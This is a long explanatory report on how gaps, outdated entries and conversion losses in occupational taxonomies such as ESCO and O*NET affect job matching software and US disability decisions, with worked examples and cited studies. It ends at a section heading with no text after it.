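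*ConFit v2* (2025) shows how much training matters for direct comparison. In finding the right CV for a job, an embedding model without special training had an nDCG of 11 out of 100, against 27 for a keyword search. The same model reached 34 when an earlier version of ConFit trained it on pairs of CVs and vacancies. But a large commercial model from OpenAI reached 39 without such training, so companies without years of hiring records can use direct comparison too.

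Codes work better than embeddings when organisations need to exchange data, because the code 2423 means the same in Lisbon and Helsinki, while developers can't compare embeddings from different models. Codes also used to be the main way to match across languages, but this is a weaker reason to use them now that a language model can translate a vacancy in seconds.

Codes also make mistakes easier to find and correct. If someone discovers that a table links the wrong occupations, a service that stores codes can list every affected CV and recalculate its scores. *Toward a traceable, explainable, and fair JD/Resume recommendation system* (2022) uses ESCO partly for this kind of traceability, but acknowledges that ESCO does not cover every field. A 2020 prototype described by NL AIC, a Dutch AI coalition, calculated the overlap between the competences in a vacancy and those in a skills list so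 that people could see the reasons for a match.

An explanation can match the score and still be wrong about the person. JobMatchAI's language model sees only the six factor scores and the graph links behind them, to keep it from inventing reasons. Vyas and colleagues checked 95 of its explanations and found no unsupported claims, although 28 failed to mention the factor that contributed most. If the program had wrongly inferred ten skills for a trainee, the explanation would have cited them as strengths, and this check would have missed the error.

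A developer can combine the two approaches by using codes to exchange data and explain matches, and text to rank them. Decorte and colleagues' model falls between the two, because its word weights show which words in a sentence led to each ESCO skill. A recruiter could see that "payroll" produced "manage payroll" and reject a match that came from the wrong word.

### Tests with and without a taxonomy

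Few studies have measured whether a taxonomy improves the ranking. Alonso and colleagues tested whether their O*NET method could find the right occupation for each of 105 CVs, and whether it could pick the one suitable vacancy out of ten for each of another 100 CVs. The method beat the researchers' own baselines on both tasks. In the second task, it assigned each vacancy to an O*NET occupation and then chose among those occupations, so it could not choose between two vacancies with the same code.

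*CareerBERT* (2025) converts CVs and ESCO occupations into embeddings in the same vector space and compares them. In its preliminary experiments, ESCO's written descriptions worked better than its skill lists or job titles. The experiments tested how well EURES job adverts were matched to the correct ESCO occupation, so they don't show which candidates an employer would have wanted. But they suggest that programs using only ESCO's skill links may leave out the most useful part of each occupation's record.

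The closest to a direct test is by Vyas and colleagues, who switched parts of JobMatchAI on and off. They used 1,283 New York City government jobs and relied on human judgements of which jobs were relevant to each search:

| What the system used | nDCG for the first 10 results | Relevant jobs found in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.756 | 57% |
| Keywords and embeddings | 0.771 | 42% |
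| Keywords and skill graph | 0.776 | 39% |
| All three | 0.780 | 35% |
| All three, re-sorted by the weighted total | 0.810 | 35% |

Adding the skill graph to the keywords and embeddings raised nDCG by 0.009. The confidence intervals were about 0.20 wide, so a gain that small could easily be chance. The share of relevant jobs found fell from 42% to 35%, which the researchers blame on the way the program merges its lists. The graph also includes the researchers' own synonyms, so even a clear gain could not be credited to ESCO alone.

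The full system did worst when a search and a job used different words for the same skill, which is where the graph is supposed to help most. Its average nDCG was 0.60 over six such queries, compared with 0.90 over three searches by job title. With so few queries, either average could change a good deal in a larger test.

In another experiment, the researchers changed how the program reads CVs. The original version kept only one skill per CV, and it was right 94% of the time but found just 12% of the skills. The other version kept three and added ESCO's synonyms. It found about 50% of the skills but was right only about 65% of the time. The nDCG rose from 0.791 to 0.817, so finding more skills seems to have helped more than the extra mistakes hurt. The gain may have had little to do with ESCO, because the researchers made both changes at once.

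## Jobs and skills that the taxonomies leave out or describe poorly

A program can read a CV correctly, score it with a sensible formula and still overlook a suitable person because the taxonomy has no good entry for that person's work. The job may be too new to have a code, or the work may be unpaid and so fall outside the classification. Sometimes an entry exists but describes the job as it was years ago or as people do it in another country.

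### Old names for changing work

*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* compared the 2018 and 2022 editions of both databases. Apart from minor edits such as corrected labels, 96% of ESCO's occupations and 86% of O*NET's stayed the same. O*NET changed more, partly because the new edition of the SOC split and merged some occupations.

The researchers then compared the tasks of O*NET occupations that matched one-to-one between the two editions. The set of tasks had changed in 46% of them, although the code and title had not. Hand packers, team assemblers, dietitians and advertising managers were among those that changed most. Tasks had often moved from core to supplemental, or the reverse.

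The paper concludes that work changes faster than the names for it. That is probably right, but the 46% is a poor measure of how much faster. O*NET usually surveys about 99 occupations a year, so it would have surveyed some 400 in those four years, or 43% of the 923 it has data for. An occupation rarely gets a new task list unless someone has surveyed its workers, so the 46% may mostly reflect which records O*NET had updated. The jobs in the other 54% could have changed just as much. Chen and colleagues point out that O*NET's task list for computer programmers changed little between 2015 and 2026, although programmers' work changed a great deal in that time.

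A study of Chinese job adverts from 2022 to 2026 found that tasks a language model could largely take over became rarer, mainly because employers posted fewer vacancies for the occupations that contain them. The mix of tasks stayed about the same in the occupations that employers kept advertising. By contrast, a study it cites of a century of American newspaper adverts found that most of the change in tasks happened within job titles. The two results are compatible, since four and a half years is a short time and employers may change a job before they rewrite the advert. They suggest that a task list a few years old does limited harm, but one from a decade or two ago could do a lot.

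Some companies change what an occupation involves before others do. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* describes an advert for a "journeyman electrician" from Base Power, a Texas company that provides home batteries. The job needs the usual licence and skills, plus knowledge of systems that let power flow from the battery back to the grid. O*NET's record for electricians doesn't fully cover this. A program that matched the advert only to O*NET's tasks would leave out the battery work and treat every licensed electrician as equally suitable. By contrast, O*NET's tasks for car mechanics are up to date, although some training courses still teach carburettors, which new cars have not had for 30 years.

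AI also explains little of what is missing from O*NET. The Stanford researchers who interviewed workers in six occupations added or reworded 137 duties. According to EconoTimes, a research post by the company Mercor attributed only five of these (less than 4%) to AI, including prompt design and the review of AI-written legal material, even though the occupations included software engineering. Most of the missing duties were presumably ordinary work that O*NET's surveys had never recorded. About 30 of the 118 O*NET tasks in the comparison had no match in the researchers' list. Some of those may be obsolete, but the workers could also have forgotten to mention rare duties.

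Employers may ask for a skill years before a taxonomy connects it with the occupation. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* identified skills that O*NET's 2022 tasks implied for an occupation but its 2018 tasks did not, then searched for them in 14 million adverts that Chinese listed companies posted between 2018 and 2022. Companies with more AI patents listed more of these skills before the 2022 update. The measure is rough, because a skill counted as implied if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.6 to that of a task, so a skill could count as new just because O*NET had reworded the task. If the finding holds, a program that infers skills from job titles will be least reliable for the companies that adopt new technology first.

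### How long a new occupation waits for a code

O*NET's list of occupations follows the SOC, which the US government last revised in 2018 and plans to replace in 2028. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the government asked for comments between June and August 2024, and a committee of federal agencies was to prepare its first recommendations by the end of 2025. The final list is due in 2027. The public must see the recommendations before the list is final, but the timetable gives no date for publishing them.

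A kind of job that employers began advertising in 2019 will therefore get its own SOC code nine years later, if it gets one. O*NET then has to adopt the new list and survey the workers. It can add a new job sooner if the job fits inside an existing SOC occupation, because O*NET can split that occupation further.

The committee does not add an occupation just because employers use the title. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, the work must differ enough from existing occupations, and the Bureau or the Census Bureau must be able to collect data on it. There is no minimum size, so a small occupation concentrated in a few industries or regions may qualify. A larger one spread across the economy may not, because it would be hard to pick up in surveys. The committee also prefers new occupations that convert easily to the old ones, to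 keep statistics comparable over time.

Jobs without their own code go into residual groups whose names end in "All Other". These groups make national totals add up, but two people in the same group may have little in common, so a matching program should give these codes much less weight than ordinary ones. The Bureau says it does not consider the needs of non-statistical users, who include developers of matching software, when it makes revisions.

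ESCO can add occupations without waiting for the ILO, as it did in May 2024. But each new occupation has to go into one of ISCO-08's four-digit groups, which date from 2008. The previous edition of ISCO dates from 1988. Adding an occupation to ESCO also doesn't help with CVs that have only an ISCO-08 code, as many on EURES do.

Brookings reports that biomechatronics technicians, who maintain automated machinery in drug factories, don't yet show up clearly in the traditional sources. It grouped workers by the skills and experience in CVs and job adverts, and estimates that the number who maintain machines in pharmaceutical manufacturing rose from about 26,000 in 2008 to 57,000 in 2025. Companies such as Eli Lilly and Fujifilm want people who know both industrial controls and the rules of drug manufacturing, and a community college in North Carolina is preparing a course for them.

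A job title missing from a taxonomy can still get a code if the taxonomy includes the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics files "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse" under registered nurses and "Automotive Fuel Injection Servicer" under car mechanics. Those codes are correct, and a job title lookup can find them if someone has listed the titles. But the registered nurse code does not cover everything a hospital needs in a coronary care nurse. Similarly, a general machinery maintenance code would be defensible for a technician who maintains drug manufacturing equipment, but it would omit the knowledge of drug manufacturing, which is probably the hardest part of the job to recruit for. A program that also compares the text of job ads and résumés could recover that detail.

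Another approach is to build the list from job adverts, as Chen and colleagues did. They had a language model extract short phrases from 2.31 million Chinese job descriptions, then merged phrases that meant the same thing, including 797 wordings of "maintain client relationships". This produced 20,721 requirements, such as certificates and abilities, and 44,479 tasks, which a program can look for in new adverts every month. This is far quicker than surveying workers. However, the researchers fixed the vocabulary after checking it, so the monthly scans count only known phrases, and adding a new task would require another round of extraction. The method also misses work that employers don't describe in adverts.

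### Unpaid, informal and platform work

The SOC covers work for pay or profit, including unpaid work in a family business, and excludes occupations that only volunteers do. Someone who kept the books in a relative's shop without pay therefore has an occupation, but someone who spent the same years caring for a parent does not. Neither the carer nor a volunteer who ran a charity's payroll has a job title from which a program can infer skills.

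ESCO's omission of unpaid care and housework affects women most. *Mapping the Unseen Economy* (Meyer, Khan and Ouahioune, 2024) reports that women worldwide spend 2.8 hours a day more than men on this work, which adds up to six or seven years over a working life. It describes how Tabiya, a non-profit that grew out of a research programme at Oxford, extends ESCO to cover it.

Tabiya used surveys, interviews and existing research to learn how people spend their time. It then matched unpaid activities such as childcare, cooking and managing a household budget to skills that employers already value, and placed the activities within ESCO's structure. ESCO already lists many of these skills but links them only to paid occupations, which accounts for much of the gap in its coverage of unpaid work. If a matching program has a list of the skills used in caring for a parent, it can treat that care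 much like a past job.

People must also mention their unpaid work, which few do on a CV. Benisis and Preta (2024) explain in *Exploring Compass* that Tabiya's chatbot, Compass, first asks people about their experiences, including unpaid, informal and volunteer work as well as jobs. It then asks open questions about each one, extracts the responsibilities and links them to skills. For example, someone who says they looked after a grandmother might then describe organising her medicines and clinic visits, which are specific enough for the program to link to skills.

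It is difficult to decide how much credit to give skills from unpaid work. Meyer and colleagues warn that if the taxonomy implies that these skills are equivalent to formal qualifications, employers may dismiss the whole exercise, and people would have less reason to train. This is hard to avoid in ESCO, which has no proficiency levels to distinguish someone who has cooked for a family of five from a hotel chef. A matching program could record where each skill came from and let employers decide how much it counts, though some would filter out skills from unpaid work.

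Informal paid work exists on an even larger scale. The OECD's *Breaking the Vicious Circles of Informal Employment and Low‑Paying Work* puts the number of informal workers at nearly 2 billion. Many do jobs that have good codes, such as cooking or building, but they lack a job title, an employer's name and dates, which make up most of what a program reads on a CV.

Tabiya is working with Harambee, a South African youth employment organisation, on a version for that country, where 750,000 young women say homemaking keeps them out of the labour market. Tabiya's *Open-Source Solutions for Economic Opportunity* also lists pilots in Kenya and Ethiopia, and reports that randomised trials are testing all of Tabiya's tools. Its figure of 5 million jobseekers "impacted" does not show whether they found work. The trials should be more informative, especially if they separate the effect of the taxonomy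 from the effect of talking to the chatbot, which might help people write a better CV whatever codes it assigns.

An extension of a taxonomy also goes out of date when the taxonomy is updated. Tabiya's *Digital Public Infrastructure for Global Youth Employment* presents an open dataset built on ESCO version 1.1.1, from 2022, which lacks the occupations added since. To keep the dataset current, Tabiya has to merge its own entries with each ESCO release and check whether the links still make sense.

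Some paid online platform work is missing. Cohere (2026) points out that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, who do tasks such as labelling images or grading answers for AI systems. Someone with three years of this experience would probably get the code for a general clerical occupation. A vacancy for an experienced data labeller would get the same code, so the two might still match, but the vacancy would also match thousands of clerks who have never done the work.

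### American ratings for jobs elsewhere

Developers outside the United States often use O*NET because they have no local equivalent. China's official classification has no task statements, according to Chen and colleagues, and *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* used American task lists to judge which skills in Chinese adverts were normal for an occupation. In the UK, the Skills and Productivity Board's *Review of skills taxonomies* (2022) started from O*NET and examined what ESCO and three other taxonomies could add. The board valued O*NET's regular updates and free access but concluded that no taxonomy suits every purpose.

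Applying O*NET's ratings in another country assumes that the job is the same there as in the United States, which may not be true. Chen and colleagues found that core bookkeeping made up 68% of the tasks in Chinese adverts for the lowest-paid accountants and 49% for the highest-paid, whose employers asked for more compliance work and data analysis. If 80% of a country's accountants had the first kind of job and 20% had the second, bookkeeping would make up about 64% of the average accountant's tasks (0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 49). With the proportions reversed, it would make up about 53%. Two countries could therefore have different averages even if each kind of accountant did the same work in both, and O*NET's average reflects the American mix of employers.

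Using one country's occupational data in another should cause larger errors for some occupations than for others. Adverts for Java developers listed nearly the same tasks at every level of experience, and only 3% to 5% asked for a certificate, so one country's average might work reasonably well elsewhere. Accounting data would probably transfer less well, because the work also depends on local law and licences. O*NET's Job Zones are particularly risky to use abroad because they reflect American education. In a country that trains technicians through apprenticeships, few applicants may have the degree that O*NET treats as typical, and a filter that requires it would reject qualified people.

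In a research brief, the ILO questions whether O*NET and ESCO transfer to emerging economies, and notes that most skills research has focused on Europe and the United States. Tabiya argues that a taxonomy that doesn't reflect how people in poorer countries make a living could worsen inequalities. It adds in its documentation that many of these countries have no framework of their own, or an outdated one, so developers who reject the foreign database may have no usable alternative.

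One compromise is to keep the American tasks and rate them separately for each country. *Global Automation Atlas* does this for 18,797 O*NET tasks in 124 countries, which account for about 99% of the world's population and output. Its ratings concern how far technology could affect each task, so a matching service could use the method but would need its own ratings. The Atlas also omits any task that O*NET omits, so a task common in Kenyan shops but unknown in American ones would be missing even from the ratings for Kenya.

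Countries can also write their own taxonomies, but each new one needs a crosswalk, and converting between taxonomies loses information. The OECD's *Building a common skills language* warns that this kind of fragmentation makes taxonomies less effective and creates difficulties for learners, employers and training providers. Adding local entries to a shared taxonomy, as in Tabiya's South African version, avoids some of these problems as long as the shared entries keep their original codes.

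To measure the problem in a given country, a developer could choose 30 common occupations, give local workers O*NET's own questionnaires and compare their answers with the American ratings. The sample would have to be large enough to detect real differences despite the wide margins of error in O*NET's figures.

### Feminine job titles and thin languages

ESCO's labels for a baker, "boulanger" in French and "Bäcker/in" in German, show how gender can affect a title lookup. A Frenchwoman is likely to write "boulangère" on her CV, and a German woman "Bäckerin". Neither is identical to the label, so an exact lookup finds these women only if ESCO lists the feminine forms as alternative labels or the developer has written a rule for the endings. A Frenchman who writes "boulanger" matches the label, but a German man who writes "Bäcker" has the same problem as the women.

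Embeddings reduce the gap, and the most accurate systems in the 2025 TalentCLEF contest treated masculine and feminine titles almost identically. Small differences can still matter if a program has a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, a classifier that gives "boulanger" 0.47 and "boulangère" 0.44 would code the man's job and leave the woman's uncoded. A developer can test for this by running both forms of every title through the program and counting how often their codes differ.

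The number of names listed for each occupation also varies, from 1 to 90 in an English copy of ESCO on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. A plain title lookup will therefore work far better for some occupations than for others.

ESCO's job names in other languages depend partly on English. The European Commission's *Note on ESCO developments* (2023) reports that the Commission's search of online vacancies added about 50 names for new occupations to the English version. Translation gives every other language an entry, but a translated English nickname can be a phrase that employers in Estonia, for example, don't use. For version 1.2, the Commission asked each country to confirm at least one alternative label, which helps but adds few names.

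Gaps in ESCO's language coverage also carry over into models trained on it. *ESCOXLM-R (2023)* presents a language model trained on about 3.72 million ESCO descriptions in 27 languages. ESCO added Ukrainian too late for it to be included, so the model processes Ukrainian CVs using only its earlier training in the language. Retraining would fix this, but a company that downloaded the model has no reason to notice the gap.

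It is harder to say whether the taxonomies describe jobs held mostly by women in less detail, but the SOC's rules do put some of these jobs at a disadvantage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that data on people who work in private homes come mainly from household surveys, which collect too little about each job to support fine distinctions. Nannies, cleaners and home carers, who are mostly women, are therefore less likely to get separate codes than office or factory workers, whose employers can describe the duties. The same rules also affect self-employed workers, many of whom are men in skilled trades.

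A direct test would compare the number of labels, skills and tasks in each record with the share of women in the occupation, allowing for the occupation's size. The databases and employment statistics by sex are public, so the test would cost little. Judging whether the records contain the right details would require people who do the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists care workers among the possible additions to the 2028 SOC. If the committee agrees, O*NET would have a new occupation to survey and rate.

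## How one error reaches the person looking for work

A mistake in ESCO or O*NET does harm only after a program reads the entry, turns it into a code or a score, and uses the result to decide which vacancies to show job seekers or which candidates to show employers. Nobody appears to have followed one error through a working service. Researchers have measured some of the steps separately, and the rest can only be inferred from how the programs work.

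### A missing occupation

O*NET has no separate occupation for data labellers, so a program has to either give them the nearest code or leave their jobs uncoded.

If the matching software gives a data labeller the nearest code, probably a general clerical one, the jobseeker gets vacancies for filing and reception work. These look reasonable for a clerk, and unless the service displays the code, the jobseeker can't tell why they came up. If the software also infers skills, it adds a clerk's skills to the profile. An employer looking for a data labeller then has to find this person in a list of clerks.

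If the program leaves a job uncoded, an employer who searches by occupation code won't find the person. The jobseeker sees only that there are few results. In the Flemish CVs that Johary and colleagues coded, 6.9% of jobs (about 137,000) ended up as "unknown", though ESCO probably had a suitable entry for many of them. *STEP* (2026), which describes a system for recommending career moves, uses the same coding rules and also marks a job as unknown if its description is uninformative. An uncoded job in the middle of a career gives such a system less information, and the user may never learn that it ignored those years.

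### A wrong skill link

Suppose a human resources vacancy takes its ten essential skills from ESCO, and the people partner has seven of them. The skill score is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70, and the service shows employers everyone who scores at least 0.60. If ESCO's editors then wrongly mark two more skills as essential, the score falls to 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, and the people partner disappears from the employer's list.

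The mistake raises the number of skills an applicant needs from six to eight. Someone with nine of the original ten skills still passes, with a score of 0.75, so the error removes only people who were already near the cut-off. The employer sees a shorter list and may conclude that few people want the job. A rejected applicant may see nothing, or a message naming two missing skills that the job doesn't require.

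Inferring skills from occupation codes makes this less fair. If another applicant's CV has the code for human resources officer, the program assumes that person has all 12 skills, including the two wrong ones, and the score stays at 1.00. The error therefore does the most harm to people whose job titles the program failed to recognise and to people moving in from another occupation.

Leaving out a skill has the opposite effect. If ESCO lists only eight of the ten skills the job needs, and the people partner lacks both omitted skills, the score rises to 7 ÷ 8, or 0.88. The employer then interviews someone who can't do part of the job.

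ESCO has contained wrong links between occupations and skills, such as "find grants" for recycling specialists. But a wrong link does little damage if a matching program takes the required skills from the job advert, and it is unclear how many services rely on ESCO's list instead.

### An outdated rating

A program that compares O*NET profiles can recommend the wrong job because a rating is ten years out of date. Suppose an occupation scored 45 out of 100 for knowledge of computers in its last survey, but workers today would rate it 65. A jobseeker who scores 65 differs from the old rating by 20 points and from another occupation, rated 55, by 10, so the program recommends the other occupation first. With a current rating, the difference from the first occupation would be zero.

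The jobseeker sees an ordinary list of suggestions with no dates. For someone who scores 45, the program instead puts the changed occupation at the top, and the person finds out in an interview that it now needs more computer knowledge.

How quickly ratings go out of date depends on what they measure. According to the US Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project*, Bureau of Labor Statistics research found that updating data on what jobs demand every five to ten years is enough to capture changes. O*NET's surveys take more than nine years on average to cover every occupation, so they only just meet that standard. But the research was for a survey of things like physical demands and training time, which probably change more slowly than the use of software.

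There is better evidence that gaps in O*NET affect a calculation other than job matching, the estimate of how exposed an occupation is to AI. The Stanford researchers who interviewed 132 workers found that fuller task lists can change these estimates, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*. Suppose exposure is the share of tasks that AI could do. If O*NET lists 20 tasks for an occupation and AI could do ten, the exposure is 50%. If interviews add 12 tasks and AI could do two of those, it falls to 12 ÷ 32, or about 38%. A match score based on tasks would shift in much the same way.

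### A lossy conversion

*Testing Common Causality of Covariates*, an economics paper on rules about asking job applicants for their criminal records, happens to count what a conversion can lose. *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) needed to sort American workers into high and low Job Zones, the O*NET levels of education and experience. The workers' records had census codes, so the researcher converted those to SOC codes and then looked up the Job Zones:

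| Result of the conversion | Census codes |
|---|---|
| All matching occupations have the same Job Zone | 375 |
| Different Job Zones, but all high or all low | 56 |
| A mixture of high and low | 32 |
| No Job Zone | 16 |
| No matching occupation | 2 |

The last three rows cover 50 of the 481 codes. Because of these codes, 241,090 of about 2.16 million worker records (11%) had no usable level. The researcher left those levels blank instead of guessing.

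Developers of a matching service might prefer to fill the gaps with averages. If one code covers a Zone 2 occupation and a Zone 4 occupation, the average is Zone 3, which is wrong for both. A graduate then sees jobs that need less education than they have, and someone without a degree sees jobs that need more. Employers who search EURES have a similar problem with CVs that carry only an ISCO-08 code.

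Conversion errors can also reach the tests that researchers use to check hiring software. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how names on CVs affect hiring by language models, built its test CVs by converting ESCO codes to O*NET codes. Each job on a CV then received a title and four tasks from O*NET. If the crosswalk matched an occupation badly, the CV would have the title and tasks of a different occupation. This shouldn't create a false difference between two names on otherwise identical CVs, but a result reported for one occupation might apply to another.

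### When two steps go wrong

A match often needs both a correct occupation code and correct skills. In the tests by Saroglou and colleagues, the best top-1 accuracy was 53.9% for occupations and 39.7% for skills. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that one title and one skill are both right is:

0.539 × 0.397 = 0.21, or about 21%

This figure combines accuracies measured on two different sets of test vacancies and does not describe any deployed system. A real service could use better models, show several suggestions or ask users to confirm their codes. Multiplying the 81% that Achananuparp and Lim reported for O*NET codes by the 51% that Decorte and colleagues reported for skills gives about 41%, but no system uses that combination either.

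The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a vague CV makes both steps harder. Without independence, the same two accuracies allow any result from 0% to 39.7%. Some models also share mistakes. Decorte and colleagues trained a job title model on the skills that their own extraction model had found in adverts. If the extraction model often misread a phrase, the title model would have learned from the misreading.

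On the other hand, two wrong codes can still produce a correct match. If a program codes every "people partner" as a human resources manager, in both CVs and vacancies, a jobseeker with that title still matches a vacancy for one. The errors cause harm when the two sides get different codes, for example because a jobseeker picks from a menu while software codes the vacancy. Such disagreement is common. In American employer filings that Meisenbacher and colleagues analysed, each distinct job title had an average of 20.8 different occupation codes. Some titles, such as "analyst", cover many occupations, but few cover 20.

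### Measured and inferred steps

For each fault, the available measurements stop before the point where a person gets or misses a job:

| Fault | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Missing occupation | 6.9% of jobs on Flemish CVs received no code | Which vacancies those people missed |
| Wrong skill link | The Commission found and removed some wrong links | How many applicants the links pushed below a cut-off |
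| Outdated rating | Fuller task lists change estimates of exposure to AI | Whether newer ratings would change job recommendations |
| Lossy conversion | 11% of records in one American dataset lost their education level | How many matches such losses prevent |

Two studies come closer to showing the effect on job seekers. JobMatchAI's rankings improved when its developers changed how it reads skills from CVs, so skill extraction can affect who appears near the top. In the Swiss trial, recommendations based partly on tested skills shortened unemployment for one small group. But the trial used the same O*NET ratings for these recommendations and for those based on past jobs, so it did not test the effect of errors in O*NET.

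### Many employers using the same list

An applicant wrongly rejected by one company's software can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if other companies' software has the same fault. Suppose five employers' programs each wrongly reject 30% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all the errors come from one faulty ESCO entry, the chance is 30%. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but with the shared entry they all fall on the same people.

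The nearest measurement is of language models rather than taxonomies. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models from different companies, each in a base version trained only to continue text and a post-trained version trained further to follow instructions. Each model read a vacancy and two invented applicant profiles, then chose which applicant to interview. The researchers created ten such comparisons for each of 76 occupations and varied one applicant's apparent race, sex and age.

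An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. This happened to 5.6% of applicants with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. If each model were equally likely to favour either applicant and decided independently of the others, the figure would be about 1%.

Much of the increase in agreement may reflect better judgement. The fit between an applicant's background and the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' decisions, up from 9.3%. Good recruiters should agree when one applicant is clearly stronger. But the models also shared a bias against older applicants. After post-training, they excluded about 20% of applicants in the older group and 14.5% in the younger one.

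The study shows how agreement between hiring systems can leave some people with nowhere else to apply. This reasoning should carry over to a shared taxonomy, but the size of the effect does not. Bone and colleagues did not test any program that used ESCO or O*NET to score people, and they gave all ten models the same instructions and short, artificial profiles. Real employers set different cut-offs and consider different things, such as location and pay, which would make their mistakes coincide less often. But if several employers buy the same matching software, a faulty entry could make their mistakes coincide more often than in the experiment.

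### Old versions

A correction to ESCO reaches jobseekers only when the services they use adopt it. Version 1.2 came out in May 2024, but several papers from 2026 use earlier releases. Sun trained a skill extraction model on the 13,896 skills in version 1.1.2, and *STEP* assigns occupation codes from the same version. Veys and colleagues ran a skill extraction contest using version 1.1.0, which was almost five years old when their paper appeared in November 2026.

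Researchers may have a good reason to test on older versions of ESCO, since they need to compare their scores with earlier ones and people labelled many of the test sentences with older entries. But they can still use a newer version. Achananuparp and Lim tested their method on the 13,939 skills in version 1.2, using adverts that people had labelled before that version existed.

Old versions matter more once a developer puts a model into a product. Models trained on version 1.1 had no examples in their training data of the entries that version 1.2 added. The developer can add these entries to the list that the program searches, but the model may recognise them less well. If the developer doesn't add them, a vacancy for one of the new occupations gets an older code. An applicant whose CV was coded by a more up-to-date service fails to match that vacancy, even though both programs worked as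 designed.

A new version of ESCO takes two years to prepare, and EURES takes at least another 14 months to adopt it, so a missing occupation could take more than three years to appear there. The wait is longer for a job that employers have only just begun to advertise, because the Commission first looks for titles that are already common.

### Adverts that feed the next version

The Commission uses Europass profiles, among other sources, to find entries missing from ESCO, but anyone who publishes a profile on EURES has to choose skills from ESCO. Some of the evidence about what ESCO lacks therefore comes from people who had to describe their skills in ESCO's terms.

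Suppose 1,000 human resources workers create profiles and 300 of them do onboarding. The form lists "recruit employees" and "train employees" but not "onboarding". If 240 of the 300 pick one of the listed skills and only 60 type in "onboarding", a search will find it in 6% of the profiles instead of 30%. An editor might reasonably decide that 6% is too low to justify a new entry. The form for the next version would then leave it out too, and the next search would produce the same low figure.

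Software can strengthen the loop. If a program has coded the vacancies, every job in a count of the codes will appear to fit some ESCO occupation, because the program always returns the nearest one. The Commission uses the vacancy texts themselves, outside suggestions and expert checks, which should weaken the loop, but nobody seems to have measured how strong it is.

Taxonomies that AI builds directly from adverts have a related problem. *Building Data-Driven Occupation Taxonomies* (2025) describes a method in which language models create a list of occupations from job postings, and other language models use the list to label postings set aside for testing. One of the scores is coverage, the share of jobs that get a specific label instead of "Other", so a posting with a wrong but specific label still counts as covered. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the list omits work that employers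 never advertise, because that work is missing from both sets of postings.

That paper's comparison is also a little unfair to ESCO. The full classification was too long for the language models to process at once, so the paper used only the four- and five-digit codes. As a result, ESCO may appear to lack occupations that it lists at more detailed levels.

### Old job descriptions and disability benefits

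The best-documented harm from an outdated list of occupations comes from the US disability system and did not involve AI matching. To receive benefits, adults must be unable to do their previous work or any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. Other work counts even if it isn't nearby or no employer has a vacancy. Staff therefore need a list of existing jobs and what each one requires.

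Their main source is still the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which O*NET replaced in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025), the Department of Labor last updated the Dictionary in 1991, and most of its entries date from 1977. It lists more than 12,000 occupations, and the Department designed it to help place people in jobs, not to decide who is disabled.

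State offices assess claims in five steps, and in the last they decide whether the claimant could do other work. For some claimants, a table of age, education, work experience and physical strength determines the answer. If the table doesn't fit the case, the office can generally support a denial by naming three occupations that the person could still do. Vocational experts sometimes advise on this. A Social Security Administration message to staff describes three searchable databases of the Dictionary that staff may use, so the process relies on people looking up entries.

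Robert Heard was one of the claimants affected by the old entries. According to a 2022 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Press Herald, he could supposedly still find work sorting nuts, inspecting dowels and processing eggs. The investigation reports that the old data blocks thousands of claimants a year at this last step.

In 2022, the ability to do other work was the reason for 35.8% of initial denials to workers claiming disability insurance and 44.2% of denials to adults claiming under the programme for people with low incomes. These figures are an upper limit on the problem, since many of those people could probably have done jobs that do exist. The Congressional Research Service found no public estimate of how many decisions newer data would change.

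Conversely, some people may receive benefits although they could work, because the Dictionary lists few of the jobs created by modern technology. It also has no information on the mental demands of jobs, which matters for claimants with mental illness.

Converting the codes causes further problems. Government employment figures use the 867 SOC codes, each of which covers an average of about 14 Dictionary occupations. If an SOC group has 28,000 workers in 14 occupations, dividing them equally gives 2,000 nut sorters, even if there are really only 50. The agency doesn't specify how staff should make these estimates, and courts have questioned some of the numbers.

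Courts could do this because a denial can name the occupations it relies on, such as nut sorter, and anyone can then ask how many of those jobs exist. When a matching program leaves a jobseeker off a list, the jobseeker usually has no such statement to challenge. This may be one reason the disability case is much better documented.

In June 2024, the Social Security Administration stopped its staff from denying disability claims on the basis of 114 occupations that barely exist any more, such as reptile farmer and photoradio operator (*Social Security Updates Occupations List Used in Disability Evaluation Process*, 2024). For another 13, including nut sorter and microfilm processor, the agency's *Guidance Regarding the Citation of Certain Occupations at Step Five* requires evidence from a vocational expert that the work still exists in significant numbers and that the claimant could do it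 the way people do it today. Together, the two lists cover about 1% of the occupations in the Dictionary.

A ruling in the Federal Register (2024) also ended the requirement that staff resolve conflicts between an expert's evidence and the Dictionary. This makes it easier to rely on newer information, but the Dictionary is still an accepted source.

Replacing it has proved much harder. The agency rejected O*NET because it had too little detail on physical demands and nothing on mental ones. In 2012 the agency began work on a new survey with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and data on 477 occupations came out in February 2024. The project has cost more than $300 million, but the agency still needs new rules and a computer system before staff can use the data. Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025) reports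 that the administration dropped the planned rules in November 2025. Some disability advocates welcomed the decision despite the delay, because the same package might have made it harder for older people to qualify.

On 28 October 2026 the agency revised its instructions for deciding whether people can adjust to other work. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) reports that staff must still consider how far a claimant's limitations "erode the occupational base", meaning the number of unskilled occupations open to the person. The agency's figures for that base, including about 200 sedentary occupations, come from a 1966 supplement to the Dictionary.

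## Checks that catch taxonomy errors, and what the law requires

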